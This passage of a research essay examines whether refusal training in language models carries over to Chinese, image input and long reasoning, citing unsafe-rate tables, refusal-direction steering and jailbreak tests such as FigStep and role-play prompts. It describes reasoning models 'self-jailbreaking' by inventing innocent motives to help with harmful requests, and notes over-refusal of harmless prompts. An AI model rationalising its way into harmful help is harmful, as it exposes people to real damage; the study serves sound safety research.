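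The vector $\tau$ is useful for separating coverage from erosion because Meta's training produced it before the model was trained on Chinese, and no later training altered it. If adding $\tau$ makes the model refuse harmful requests in Chinese, then changes learned without the Chinese training also work in Chinese. A failure would be harder to interpret, since $\delta$ and $\tau$ alter the same weights and might interfere with each other by accident.

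### Unsafe rates in Chinese

Some versions also went through fine-tuning on about 80,000 pairs of Chinese prompts and answers written by GPT-4. Huang and colleagues compared four versions on harmful requests:

- Base-first: the base model, then Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning.
- Chat-first: the chat model, then the same Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning.
- Vector only: the base model, then Chinese pretraining, then the chat vector.
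- Fine-tuning plus vector: the base model, then Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning, then the chat vector.

They drew 200 prompts at random from each of seven categories in a Chinese safety test and had GPT-3.5 judge every reply. The table gives the percentage of replies judged unsafe, with a simple average at the bottom.

| Category | Base-first | Chat-first | Vector only | Fine-tuning plus vector |
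|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 66.0 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Unfairness and discrimination | 24.0 | 11.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Crimes | 37.5 | 14.5 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Physical harm | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Mental health | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Privacy and property | 15.5 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Ethics | 4.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 21.4 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 3.4 |

Comparing base-first with chat-first is the most informative because the two versions had identical Chinese training. Starting from the chat model cut the average by nearly two-thirds and reduced the number of unsafe replies to the 200 insult prompts from 132 to 26. On the wide reading of the argument's third premise, these reductions should not have occurred.

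The version with fine-tuning plus vector had the same Chinese training but received the preference change at the end. Its average was 18 points below that of base-first. The chat-first version's average was 13.5 points below base-first, or three-quarters of that reduction. The remaining 4.5 points are a rough estimate of how much protection was lost by training after the preference change. Most of the protection therefore survived 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese and a round of fine-tuning. The vector-only figure is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues don't report an unsafe rate for a model with Chinese pretraining and nothing else.

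Some of the paper's examples show the erosion. When a user asked in Chinese where to get illegal drugs, the chat-first version listed pharmacies, the black market and the internet, while the version with fine-tuning plus the vector declined. When a user asked how to get each new password from a bank that keeps changing them, the chat-first version suggested monitoring the bank's network traffic, while both versions with the vector refused.

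Most of the improvement came from insults, discrimination and crimes. In three other categories, even the base-first version gave unsafe replies at most 4% of the time, so there was little to improve. With 200 prompts, a rate near 13% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the difference between 13.0% and 13.5% on insults, which is one reply, is too small to matter. The fall from 66% is far too large to be due to chance.

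The preference training was less effective against requests disguised as role-play. On 1,000 such prompts, the unsafe rate was 46.6% for base-first and 31.3% for chat-first, only a third lower. Fine-tuning plus vector gave 32.1%, so we see no sign here that erosion was the problem. We would need to test the same prompts in English to know whether the training is less effective against role-play in Chinese or weak against it in both languages.

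### How new Chinese was, and which language the model refused in

LLaMA-2 had seen some Chinese before its preference training. Huang and colleagues tested a smaller chat model, with 7 billion weights, on ordinary questions in Chinese, and GPT-4 rated its answers 5.23 out of 10 without added Chinese training and 6.58 with Chinese pretraining and the chat vector. In one of their examples, LLaMA-2-chat follows a conversation in Chinese but answers in English. It could evidently understand simple Chinese much better than it could write it, and understanding matters most for recognizing a harmful request. The experiment therefore tests a weak skill that became strong, and an entirely new language would be a harder test. Huang and colleagues also had no access to Meta's RLHF data, so they could not rule out that it contained a few Chinese examples.

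The vector-only version answered the safety prompts in Chinese only 62.6% of the time and often switched to English. A refusal in English still protects the public, but it shows only that the refusal training works when the model reads Chinese, not that it governs what the model writes in Chinese. The main result doesn't depend on this, since the chat-first version replied in Chinese 99.9% of the time and the version with fine-tuning plus vector always did.

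The problem is worse in Huang and colleagues' second model, Chinese-LLaMA 13B. With the full chat vector and no fine-tuning, its average unsafe rate was 0.7%, but only 20.9% of its replies were in Chinese. When they added the vector at half strength, 99.9% of the replies were in Chinese, but the unsafe rate on insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. The model's refusals seem to have depended mainly on English. But its score for ordinary helpfulness also fell, from 7.07 to 4.61, so half the vector may have been too little to make it a working chatbot. After fine-tuning, the half-strength version answered entirely in Chinese and was almost never unsafe. That is weak evidence for the vector's effect, because the fine-tuned model had an average unsafe rate of only 1.7% without any vector.

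*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, where forcing the model to reply in the user's language could reduce safety. It recommends measuring the reply language alongside the rate of unsafe replies, which seems clearly right for any test of this kind.

Huang and colleagues ran the harmful requests only in Chinese, so their figures don't give a coverage gap for refusals. They measured toxicity in both languages by having models continue provocative sentences. Perspective API, an automatic rater of abusive text, scored the results from 0 to 1. None of these models had been fine-tuned on the GPT-4 data, so any refusals in that data didn't affect the scores.

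| Version | Toxicity in Chinese | Toxicity in English |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, then Chinese pretraining | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Chat model, then Chinese pretraining | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Base model, then Chinese pretraining, then chat vector | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The model built from the chat model was equally toxic in English and Chinese, so the coverage gap was about zero. However, the preference training had removed about two-thirds of the toxicity in English and only about one-third in Chinese, where there was less to begin with. The rater may also be worse at spotting abuse in Chinese. I put more weight on the comparison with the base model, which suggests that the preference training does cover Chinese, but only partly.

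### Why English training can work in other languages

Studies of languages that a model already knew help to explain this result. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six multilingual or mostly English models on the English preference pairs that Lee and colleagues had used on GPT-2, then tested the models in 17 languages. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt, and the researchers measured the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic. Across the languages, this share fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 55.5% to 21.4% in LLaMA-2 7B. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained less than 2% of their weights.

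In mGPT, Li and colleagues used English text to find 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that were active on toxic prompts and promoted toxic words. These neurons are multilingual. One of them promotes sexual words in several languages. Turning down the 36 neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, and DPO in English had also reduced their activity in every language. Yang and colleagues found that toxic neurons account for only a small part of DPO's effect in other models, so the 36 are unlikely to be the whole mechanism. But they do show how DPO in English alone can change what the model writes in Spanish.

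Toxicity fell more in languages whose internal representations more closely matched those of English. The researchers measured this match by how often they could find a toxic sentence's English translation from its representation alone, and this accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the drop in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least, and they also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining. A developer who adds a language could run the translation check before testing any harmful requests.

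Refusals also seem to rely on machinery shared across languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages. They computed each language's refusal direction by subtracting the model's average representation of harmless prompts from its average representation of harmful ones. When they removed the English direction, models complied with harmful requests far more often in the other languages too. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had much the same effect.

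But a shared gate doesn't guarantee equal protection. The models that Wang and colleagues tested refused harmful prompts much less often in some languages, and by far the least often in Yoruba. The researchers think this happens because models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. In the formula $\sigma(a\,h + b\,s - c)$, the same gate receives a lower value of $h$, the model's own judgment of harm.

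### Where coverage fails

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three more languages that have little training text. A higher separation score in the table means the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones more clearly. The last column gives the rate after she added the English refusal direction to the model's representations.

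| Language | Complied with harmful prompts | Separation score | Complied after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

The number of speakers doesn't explain the pattern. Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5 million, but Belarusian has more digital text and is closely related to Russian. Adding the English direction cut compliance in Bashkir and Tajik by more than half, so the model can refuse in these languages when given the signal. It still complied more than 40% of the time, which suggests that the missing signal is not the only fault. Directions Ivanova computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had little effect in any language, including their own. This makes sense if the model barely distinguishes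 harmful from harmless prompts in those languages, since the subtraction then yields mostly noise.

These figures probably overstate the danger because they count every reply that isn't a refusal, including useless ones. In Belarusian, the model complied with about 24% of the requests, but only 16% of its replies counted as successful attacks. A model that writes poor Tajik may produce many more replies that are too flawed to be harmful. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, likewise warns that refusal rates don't distinguish a well-trained model from one too weak in the language to carry out a harmful request.

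Measurements inside the model avoid some of this trouble. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and reports that in most combinations of language and model, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the refusal signal seen in English. It proposes that models represent the concepts but fail to pass them on to the refusal mechanism. As evidence, it reports that a literal translation and a culturally adapted version of a prompt had nearly the same representation. But the model could represent both versions alike without recognizing either as harmful. Ivanova's low separation scores fit the simpler explanation that the model is poor at recognizing harm in the first place.

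In both explanations, the model keeps its English refusal training, but prompts in the new language don't trigger it. Both also suggest that the results for Chinese in LLaMA-2 may not hold for every added language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* concludes that refusal training in English doesn't ensure safety in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm, and that transfer works better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

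### Adding rarer languages

Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, tried the chat vector on seven languages, including Tamil, Amharic and Burmese, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two of their tests check whether a model assigns higher probability to harmless sentences than to hateful ones. On both, the versions with the vector did better in the new languages than the original chat models. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the Llama version scored 11 points lower. The chat models also improved on the hate tests after direct training on the new languages, so some of the gain may reflect better understanding of those languages. None of these tests measures whether a model refuses requests.

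The vector also did not reliably carry over ordinary chat skills. In Bengali, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 23% to 60% in Qwen but only from 30% to 31% in Llama. If a model refuses poorly after a chat vector is added, the addition may have worked badly in that model, so an experimenter should check its ordinary skills before attributing the poor refusals to coverage.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, measured what chat models lose when they are trained on a new language. The group trained two OLMo 2 chat models on 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, making a separate model for each language. English is at least 840 times more common than any of these in Common Crawl, the web collection behind most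 of OLMo 2's pretraining, so these languages were probably closer to new than Chinese was for LLaMA-2. The average score on English safety tests, where 1 is best, fell from 0.851 to 0.797 in the 7-billion-weight model and from 0.821 to 0.737 in the 13-billion one. The smaller model's score for following precise instructions, another product of the same chat training, fell much more, from 0.675 to 0.456.

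The researchers avoided much of this damage by freezing the weights they estimated mattered most for the model's existing abilities. They ran 500 examples of the original chat data through the model and scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the signal reaching it. They then froze the half of the weight columns with the highest total scores and trained only the rest. The English safety scores were 0.850 and 0.805 after this training, and the models learned the new languages about as well as with full training. This method protects the old refusals, but English tests can't show whether the models also refuse in Igbo.

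*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) addresses the coverage problem more directly by applying safety training to the parts of a model that several languages share. In its examples from three less-resourced languages, the original model answers harmful requests and the retrained one refuses them, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. Examples are weaker evidence than refusal rates, but these are what one would expect if languages mostly share a mechanism for refusing and the less-resourced ones are weakly connected to it.

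Refusals in a new language might depend on the model's judgment of harm or on familiar wording. To find out which, a researcher could train Qwen on ordinary Tajik text that contains no refusals, then check whether the unsafe rate falls as the separation score rises. Testing the model in English at each stage would show whether the new training weakens its English refusals.

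## Image input added to a model trained to refuse in text

Many open models that accept pictures began as text-only chat models that already refused harmful requests. Developers attached a network that processes images and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. In LLaMA-2, preference training in English largely carried over to Chinese text. Refusal training carries over much less well to pictures, which reach the language model in a form that this training never included.

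### How a language model gets image input

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, followed the recipe of LLaVA-1.5, a widely copied open model with three parts. A vision encoder $V$ turns the picture $x_I$ into a list of vectors. A projector $P$, which is a small two-layer network, converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model $L$ processes them together with the vectors $e_T$ for the user's text and writes the answer $y$:

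$$e_I = V(x_I), \qquad e_{IT} = P(e_I), \qquad y = L(e_T, e_{IT}).$$

Training has two stages. The first trains only the projector, using pictures paired with text. The second, visual instruction tuning, trains both the projector and the language model to reproduce written answers to questions about pictures. The encoder stays frozen in both stages.

Visual instruction tuning therefore changes the same weights that preference training adjusted, so it could cause erosion as well as a coverage gap.

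### What image training did to LLaMA-2-chat

Lee and colleagues started with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-chat. Harmful training examples could weaken refusals on their own, so they removed every example that a safety classifier or an image filter flagged. They tested the model every 400 training steps, and its rate of unsafe responses to text requests rose as training went on.

| Measure | Before image training | After image training |
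|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate, SorryBench (text) | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| Unsafe rate, WildJailbreak (text) | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| Unsafe rate, text average | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| Unsafe rate, average of three image tests | | 96.2% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 68.0% | 19.6% |

These averages give

$$\text{erosion} = 54.4 - 10.4 = 44.0 \text{ points}$$

$$\text{coverage gap} = 96.2 - 54.4 = 41.8 \text{ points}.$$

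The erosion figure is fairly reliable because both rates come from the same text requests. The model's average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages was 51.4% before and after, so its abilities had not declined overall. Part of the erosion may be a loss of excessive caution, since the original model refused two-thirds of XSTest's harmless prompts. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with Vicuna, another chat model, the unsafe rate on text rose from 11.6% to 58.7% while refusals of harmless prompts hardly changed (27.3% to 25.3%).

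The coverage gap is much less certain because the text and image tests contain different requests. Unsafe rates also vary a great deal between tests. Lee and colleagues found a rate of 97% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on their image tests, while Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, found 49% for the same model on another image test, SafeBench, using the same automatic judge.

A better check is to compare LLaMA-2-chat with Tulu-2, which has the same architecture but had no RLHF. Its developers trained it only on written instructions and answers. After the same kind of image training, Tulu-2's unsafe rates were 64.7% on text and 95.4% on images. LLaMA-2-chat was about 10 points safer on text and no safer on images. The comparison is imperfect because Tulu-2's training data may include refusals, and image rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference. Still, it shows no sign that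 Meta's RLHF affected how the model responded to image requests.

Lee and colleagues also tried freezing layers 6 to 14 of the language model, which earlier work had linked to refusal. With those layers frozen, the unsafe rate on text was 41.3%, compared with 58.6% when they trained every layer. On images, it was 91.5%, compared with 97.3%. Freezing the layers prevented some of the loss of refusal on text but little of it on images, so the gap between the two grew.

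### Preference data with and without pictures

The researchers then ran DPO on the image-trained Tulu-2, using text-only preference data in one version and preference data with pictures in the other.

| Version of Tulu-2 | Unsafe on text | Unsafe on images | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image training only | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
| Then text-only preference data | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
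| Then preference data with pictures | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

Preference training on text-only data removed more than a third of the unsafe answers to text requests but only about a twentieth of those to image requests. Both versions of Tulu-2 could already process images when this training began, so the order of training can't explain the difference. The difference depended on whether the preference training used the skill, which fits the weaker claim that training reliably covers only the skills it exercises, regardless of when the model learned them.

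The two datasets differ in more than pictures. The dataset with pictures also reduced unsafe answers to text requests much further, so it may have been a stronger dataset overall. It also made the model refuse 42% of harmless text-only prompts, nearly three times as many as before, which suggests that some of the added safety was a general reluctance to answer. Vicuna's refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 25.3% to 57.0%.

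Refusals that a model learns from pictures can also fail to cover text. When Lee and colleagues mixed safety examples that included pictures into the visual instruction tuning of LLaMA-2-chat, the unsafe rate was 3.1% on images but 44.8% on text. Training on the safety examples in a separate, later stage brought both rates down to 0.7%, but the model then refused 73.2% of harmless prompts. Averaging this model's weights with those of a version trained on more image conversations gave the best compromise. Both unsafe rates stayed below 1%, and accuracy on questions about pictures was 61.6%, compared with 64.3% before any safety training.

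### Where image inputs land

The most direct evidence for a coverage gap comes from giving a model the same request with and without a picture. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, used 1,110 malicious questions that come with harmless pictures and make sense without them. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the questions as plain text, 61.5% with the pictures, and 56.9% with a blank image. All of the harmful content in these tests was in the text, so the images can't have hidden it.

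Liu and colleagues plotted the model's final representation of each request and found that requests with images formed a separate group from those without, even if the image was blank or covered in noise. They argue that the model fails to refuse because safety training in text taught it to refuse in the region where text inputs fall, and adding an image moves the input out of that region.

They tested this by moving the representations back while the model was answering:

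$$h^* = h_{\text{picture}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}}).$$

Here $h_{\text{picture}}$ represents the question with its real picture, $h_{\text{text}}$ the question alone, and $h_{\text{blank}}$ the question with a meaningless image. The term in brackets reverses the shift that any image causes, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Computing the shift separately for each question reduced the unsafe rate from 61.5% to 3.15%, and using a single average shift for the whole dataset reduced it to 5.4%. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about two points.

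For a blank image, a full correction restores the text-only representation, so it is almost guaranteed to work. The result with real pictures is more informative because the corrected representation still includes whatever distinguishes the picture from a blank one. The correction changed no weights, so the model must already have been able to refuse these requests. Its refusal training had survived, but inputs with images did not trigger refusals. Adding the English refusal direction had a similar effect on Belarusian prompts.

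Liu and colleagues' low unsafe rate on plain text seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that the same LLaVA model answered 58.7% of text requests unsafely. The rates probably differ because Liu and colleagues asked blunt questions, whereas WildJailbreak, which dominates Lee and colleagues' average, includes many disguised requests. Image training may leave a model's refusals of blunt requests mostly intact while making it easier to fool with disguised ones.

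*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the refusal mechanism survives. The researchers presented 972 requests both as text alone and as text with a picture. Adding the picture lowered the refusal rate from 82% to 50% in Qwen2.5-VL, from 76% to 49% in Llama-3.2-Vision, and from 42% to 0.6% in LLaVA-1.5. The researchers then computed a refusal direction from text requests and shifted the models' activations on harmless picture requests along it. The four open models tested refused between 68% and 92% of these requests. The models refused at most 8% after an equally large shift in the opposite direction, and at most 18% after one at right angles. The researchers also fine-tuned the models to move their activations on harmful picture requests past the point along this direction where refusal begins, which raised the average refusal rate to 99%.

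This shows that the models can refuse when a picture is present, but it doesn't fully explain why they usually don't. Zhang and colleagues argue that the models recognize the harmful intent, because most of the answers that weren't refusals at least partly addressed the request. But a model can represent what a user wants without representing it as harmful, and the gate may respond only to the representation of harm.

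Two other studies suggest that the model itself becomes worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that the shift makes the two harder to separate along the refusal direction. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) attributes the problem to weak attention to the dangerous parts of a picture. Its researchers made harmless versions of pictures that contained harmful written instructions, replacing them with text such as steps for making pizza dough, and kept the user's question the same. The model gave little attention to the writing in the picture, and its representations of the two versions were hard to tell apart. Moving every picture request toward refusal would not fix this, because the model would also refuse harmless requests like the one with the pizza dough recipe.

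### When training in text carries over

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They used unlearning, which trains a model away from harmful answers as well as toward refusals. In their version, training minimizes

$$-0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}} + \ell_{\text{refusal}} + \ell_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

The first two terms measure how unlikely the model is to give a harmful answer to a harmful request and how unlikely it is to refuse the same request. The third measures how far its answers to ordinary questions have moved from the original model's. Lowering the total makes harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, while keeping answers to ordinary questions about the same.

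Training only the language model, using only text, cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on new text requests from 16.2% to 6.0%. The rate fell more on two sets of attacks with pictures, from 75.7% to 7.5% and from 37.5% to 1.8%. LLaVA-1.6 gave similar results. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures stayed at about 68%.

The researchers concluded that unlearning with pictures had no added benefit and took about six times as long. The conclusion about benefit is too strong, because their unlearning data with pictures came from FigStep, a small dataset in which every picture shows a harmful request as written text. When they trained the model to refuse more varied picture requests, the unsafe rates on the two sets fell to 7.9% and 6.8%, close to the results of unlearning in text. The variety of the harmful examples probably mattered more than whether they included pictures.

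Hu and colleagues found that in four common safety tests with pictures, the text alone was harmful in almost every harmful combination of picture and text. The difference was less than one percentage point in each test. A model can therefore do well on these tests by refusing based on the words and ignoring the picture.

VLSBench is designed to remove this shortcut. Its 2,241 questions sound harmless but become risky when combined with their pictures. One example shows drugs and syringes and asks about getting fast results with "this equipment." The table gives the share of safe replies, which includes both refusals and answers with a suitable warning.

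| Model | No added safety training | Refusal training in text | Refusal training with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize that training with pictures worked better in all three models. But training in text also helped, even though the danger was apparent only from the text and picture together. Text training produced about five-sixths as much improvement as picture training in Qwen2-VL, half as much in the smaller LLaVA, and less than a third as much in the larger one. Qwen2-VL is much better at understanding pictures, so this result would be expected from Pope's argument about protein design if a better connection between pictures and language also improves coverage. The evidence is limited because VLSBench has no harmless combinations of picture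 and text, so a model that had learned to add warnings to everything would also score well. Most of Qwen2-VL's safe replies were warnings.

The representation gap does not fully explain the failures on VLSBench. If images caused unsafe responses only by moving the input out of the text region, replacing them with captions should restore safe behavior. This worked for Liu and colleagues, whose questions were openly harmful. But on a sample of 200 VLSBench questions, captions raised the rate of safe responses from 16% to 22.5% in Qwen2-VL and lowered it from 17% to 11.5% in InternVL2.5. A model may miss a danger that becomes apparent only when two harmless-looking pieces of information are combined, even if both are in text.

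Unlearning can also lower the unsafe rate by leaving a model too damaged to give many harmful answers. When Hu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to unlearn harmful answers, the model became repetitive and scored zero on two tests of general ability. Such damage can't explain all the transfer from text, since ordinary refusal training in text made the model almost as safe on the older tests and left most of its abilities intact.

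Leakage of the harmful content into the text also does not explain why text-only preference data did so little to make Tulu-2 safer on image inputs. After Hu and colleagues ran DPO on text alone, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91% of SafeBench requests safely. After Lee and colleagues' text-only DPO, Tulu-2 still answered 88% of FigStep requests unsafely, even though SafeBench and FigStep come from the same work.

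Weak training may be part of the explanation. Tulu-2 still answered 40.9% of text requests unsafely after its text-only DPO, so the training was weak even on text, where it should have worked best. If the chance of refusal follows an S-shaped curve like the one in $\sigma(a\,h + b\,s - c)$, a change in input that has a large effect near the middle of the curve will have little effect near the ends, so odds allow a fairer comparison. In Tulu-2, the training cut the odds of an unsafe answer by a factor of 2.6 on text and 2.1 on images. In Vicuna, the factors were 1.6 and 4.0. By this measure, much of the training's effect reached images, but the models were so likely to answer unsafely before training that they remained unsafe. This explanation is only approximate because an average over many different requests won't follow one curve exactly. A model that answers 90% of harmful image requests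 is also unsafe regardless of its odds before training.

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested unlearning in both directions on three models that combine images and text differently. LLaVA-1.5 uses a simple projector. InstructBLIP compresses each picture into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model. IDEFICS feeds pictures into the language model through extra attention layers placed throughout it. After unlearning in text, all three had unsafe rates below 5% on FigStep pictures, which supports the finding by Chakraborty and colleagues.

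The reverse direction, unlearning with pictures and testing on text, worked less well. LLaVA still answered 13.9% of harmful text requests unsafely, compared with 9.7% for IDEFICS and 2.8% for InstructBLIP. Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences to how the models combine the two kinds of input. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their encoders and training, and the text test had only 72 questions, so the rates represent 10, 7 and 2 unsafe answers. The two directions also used different training data and different tests, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between them comes from direction alone.

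The protection that transferred from text to pictures was fragile. The researchers made 90 new pictures of written requests in a wider range of styles, and these brought back as much as 58% to 69% of the harmful behavior that unlearning had suppressed. The paper also gives a figure of 19.2% for such attacks, so the size of the failure is uncertain. But FigStep, too, consists of pictures of written requests, so changing the style was enough to defeat some of the protection.

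*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) argues that safety learned in text stays inactive because text training doesn't change the visual pathway. It compares fine-tuning on text, on images and on both, and finds that fine-tuning on images works best. The unchanged pathway can't be the whole explanation, because Chakraborty and colleagues also left the encoder and projector unchanged, and their training in text still greatly reduced unsafe answers to requests with pictures.

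### Models that learn text and images together

Newer models may learn to process images before preference training. Google, for example, has described its Gemini models as trained on text and images together from the start. If the order of training were the main problem, these models should refuse harmful requests about as reliably with images as in text alone.

Models trained on images from early on still refuse less often when a request includes a picture. On Zhang and colleagues' 972 requests, Gemini-3-Flash refused 69.0% as text and 46.9% with a picture. GPT-5.4-mini refused 83.0% and 57.0%, although it is less clear how OpenAI trained it. Different wording probably isn't the cause, because the same two models classified the versions with and without pictures as having the same intent in at least 97% of the harmful cases. The drops of 22 and 26 points are somewhat smaller than those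 in Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision, and far smaller than the one in LLaVA-1.5. But the companies' safety training could explain the smaller drops as easily as early training on images could.

Image editing shows a similar weakness. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested systems that edit pictures according to written instructions. Gemini and GPT refused 87.1% and 81.6% of edits with unsafe wording. When the picture showed violence or hate but the instruction was neutral, such as a request to improve image quality, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4%. They also refused 14.0% and 11.5% of harmless edits to safe pictures on related themes, so unsafe content in the picture raised the refusal rate by only about 10 percentage points. These low rates aren't necessarily a failure, since sharpening a violent photograph is often legitimate. Still, the higher refusal rate for unsafe wording suggests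 that these systems base their refusals mainly on text.

The Gemini results are evidence against training order as the full explanation, because preference training can fail to cover a skill the model already had. They fit better with the Tulu-2 experiment, where the model could already process pictures but reliably refused harmful picture requests only after preference training that included pictures.

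## Reasoning training after refusal training

Many open reasoning models began as chat models that already refused harmful requests. A chat model can work through a short problem in steps, but a reasoning model writes hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Long reasoning, like Chinese in LLaMA-2, is a weak skill that later training strengthens. It also lets the model work on the request before answering, which Chinese and image input do not. That might help the model notice a harm it would otherwise have missed, or it might produce reasons to comply.

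### Learning from worked solutions or from right answers

The simpler method is imitation, in which a developer collects worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model and trains the chat model to reproduce them. The s1.1 models, which several studies use, learned long reasoning from about 1,000 solutions to science problems, math problems and puzzles. RLVR needs only the final answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the results. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely, so the model learns from its own writing rather than another model's.

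This difference seems to affect the model's other abilities. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions with imitation and with RLVR. On AIME 2024, a hard competition for American school students, accuracy rose from 13.0% to 52.0% with imitation and to 55.7% with RLVR. On four tests that need no long reasoning, such as following precise instructions, the average score fell from 45.7% to 21.1% with imitation but rose to 53.2% with RLVR. RLVR also changed the model's next-word probabilities much less. Huan and colleagues didn't measure refusals, and their starting model had no preference training to erode, but the results give a reason to expect imitation to erode preference training more than RLVR does.

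### Models that supply their own excuses

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The starting models gave unsafe responses to less than 5% of the requests. After harmless training on mathematics, science or code, the share rose to between 60% and 95%.

The reasoning models could still recognize harmful requests, and labeled them "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time when the researchers asked them to classify each one as safe or unsafe. But in their chains of thought, they often assumed an innocent motive that nobody had stated. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, and then helped. In other cases, the models assumed that the question was hypothetical,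 that it was for a story or a class, or that some legal exception might apply.

Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model produces the kind of cover story a user might otherwise invent to get around a refusal. The behavior doesn't seem to be copied from the training data, since the researchers found none of its common phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical," in the s1.1 examples. Looking for another reading of a problem is useful in mathematics, and the model may be applying that habit to requests where it causes harm, though nobody has shown this.

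GPT-5 scored each final answer from 1 to 5, and Yong and Bach counted every score above 1 as unsafe. The headline rates can therefore include mostly unhelpful answers with one useful detail, which can score a 2. This strict threshold can't explain the rise, because the starting models had unsafe rates below 5% under the same scoring.

### Erosion, a coverage gap, or an argument past the refusal

The old skill is answering directly, and the later skill is answering after long reasoning. If reasoning training had only caused erosion, the model would answer harmful requests more often even without reasoning first, whereas with only a coverage gap it would still refuse when answering directly. Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which reasoning models became much safer when researchers prevented them from thinking, which points to a coverage gap. They also distinguish self-jailbreaking, in which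 models recognize harm and then justify helping, from ordinary forgetting.

That contrast is probably too sharp. Self-jailbreaking appeared in only 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model. The s1.1-7B model had an unsafe rate of 80.2%, so if its share falls in that range, about 16% to 48% of all its answers were unsafe and came with an excuse. In its other unsafe answers, the model complied without an excuse, which looks a lot like erosion.

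Measurements inside s1.1-7B also show that training made the model more inclined to comply before it produced any reasoning to justify doing so. Yong and Bach computed one direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness, much as Zhao and colleagues had separated harmfulness from refusal. At the last token of the request, before the chain of thought begins, the original Qwen chat model had a strongly negative compliance score and s1.1-7B had a strongly positive one.

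The excuses themselves still affect whether the model complies. In 102 hand-checked cases, the researchers stopped the model at a self-jailbreaking sentence and had it write a different one instead. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements changed these scores by only −0.2 and 0.1, respectively. Strengthening the harmfulness direction after an excuse also brought back refusals.

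The formula $\sigma(a\,h + b\,s - c)$ shows how the two changes could combine. The gate that depends only on the model's judgment of harm ($a = 8$, $b = 0$, $c = 4$) refuses 98% of clearly harmful requests.

- If reasoning training makes the model more compliant by raising $c$ to 6, it still refuses 88%.
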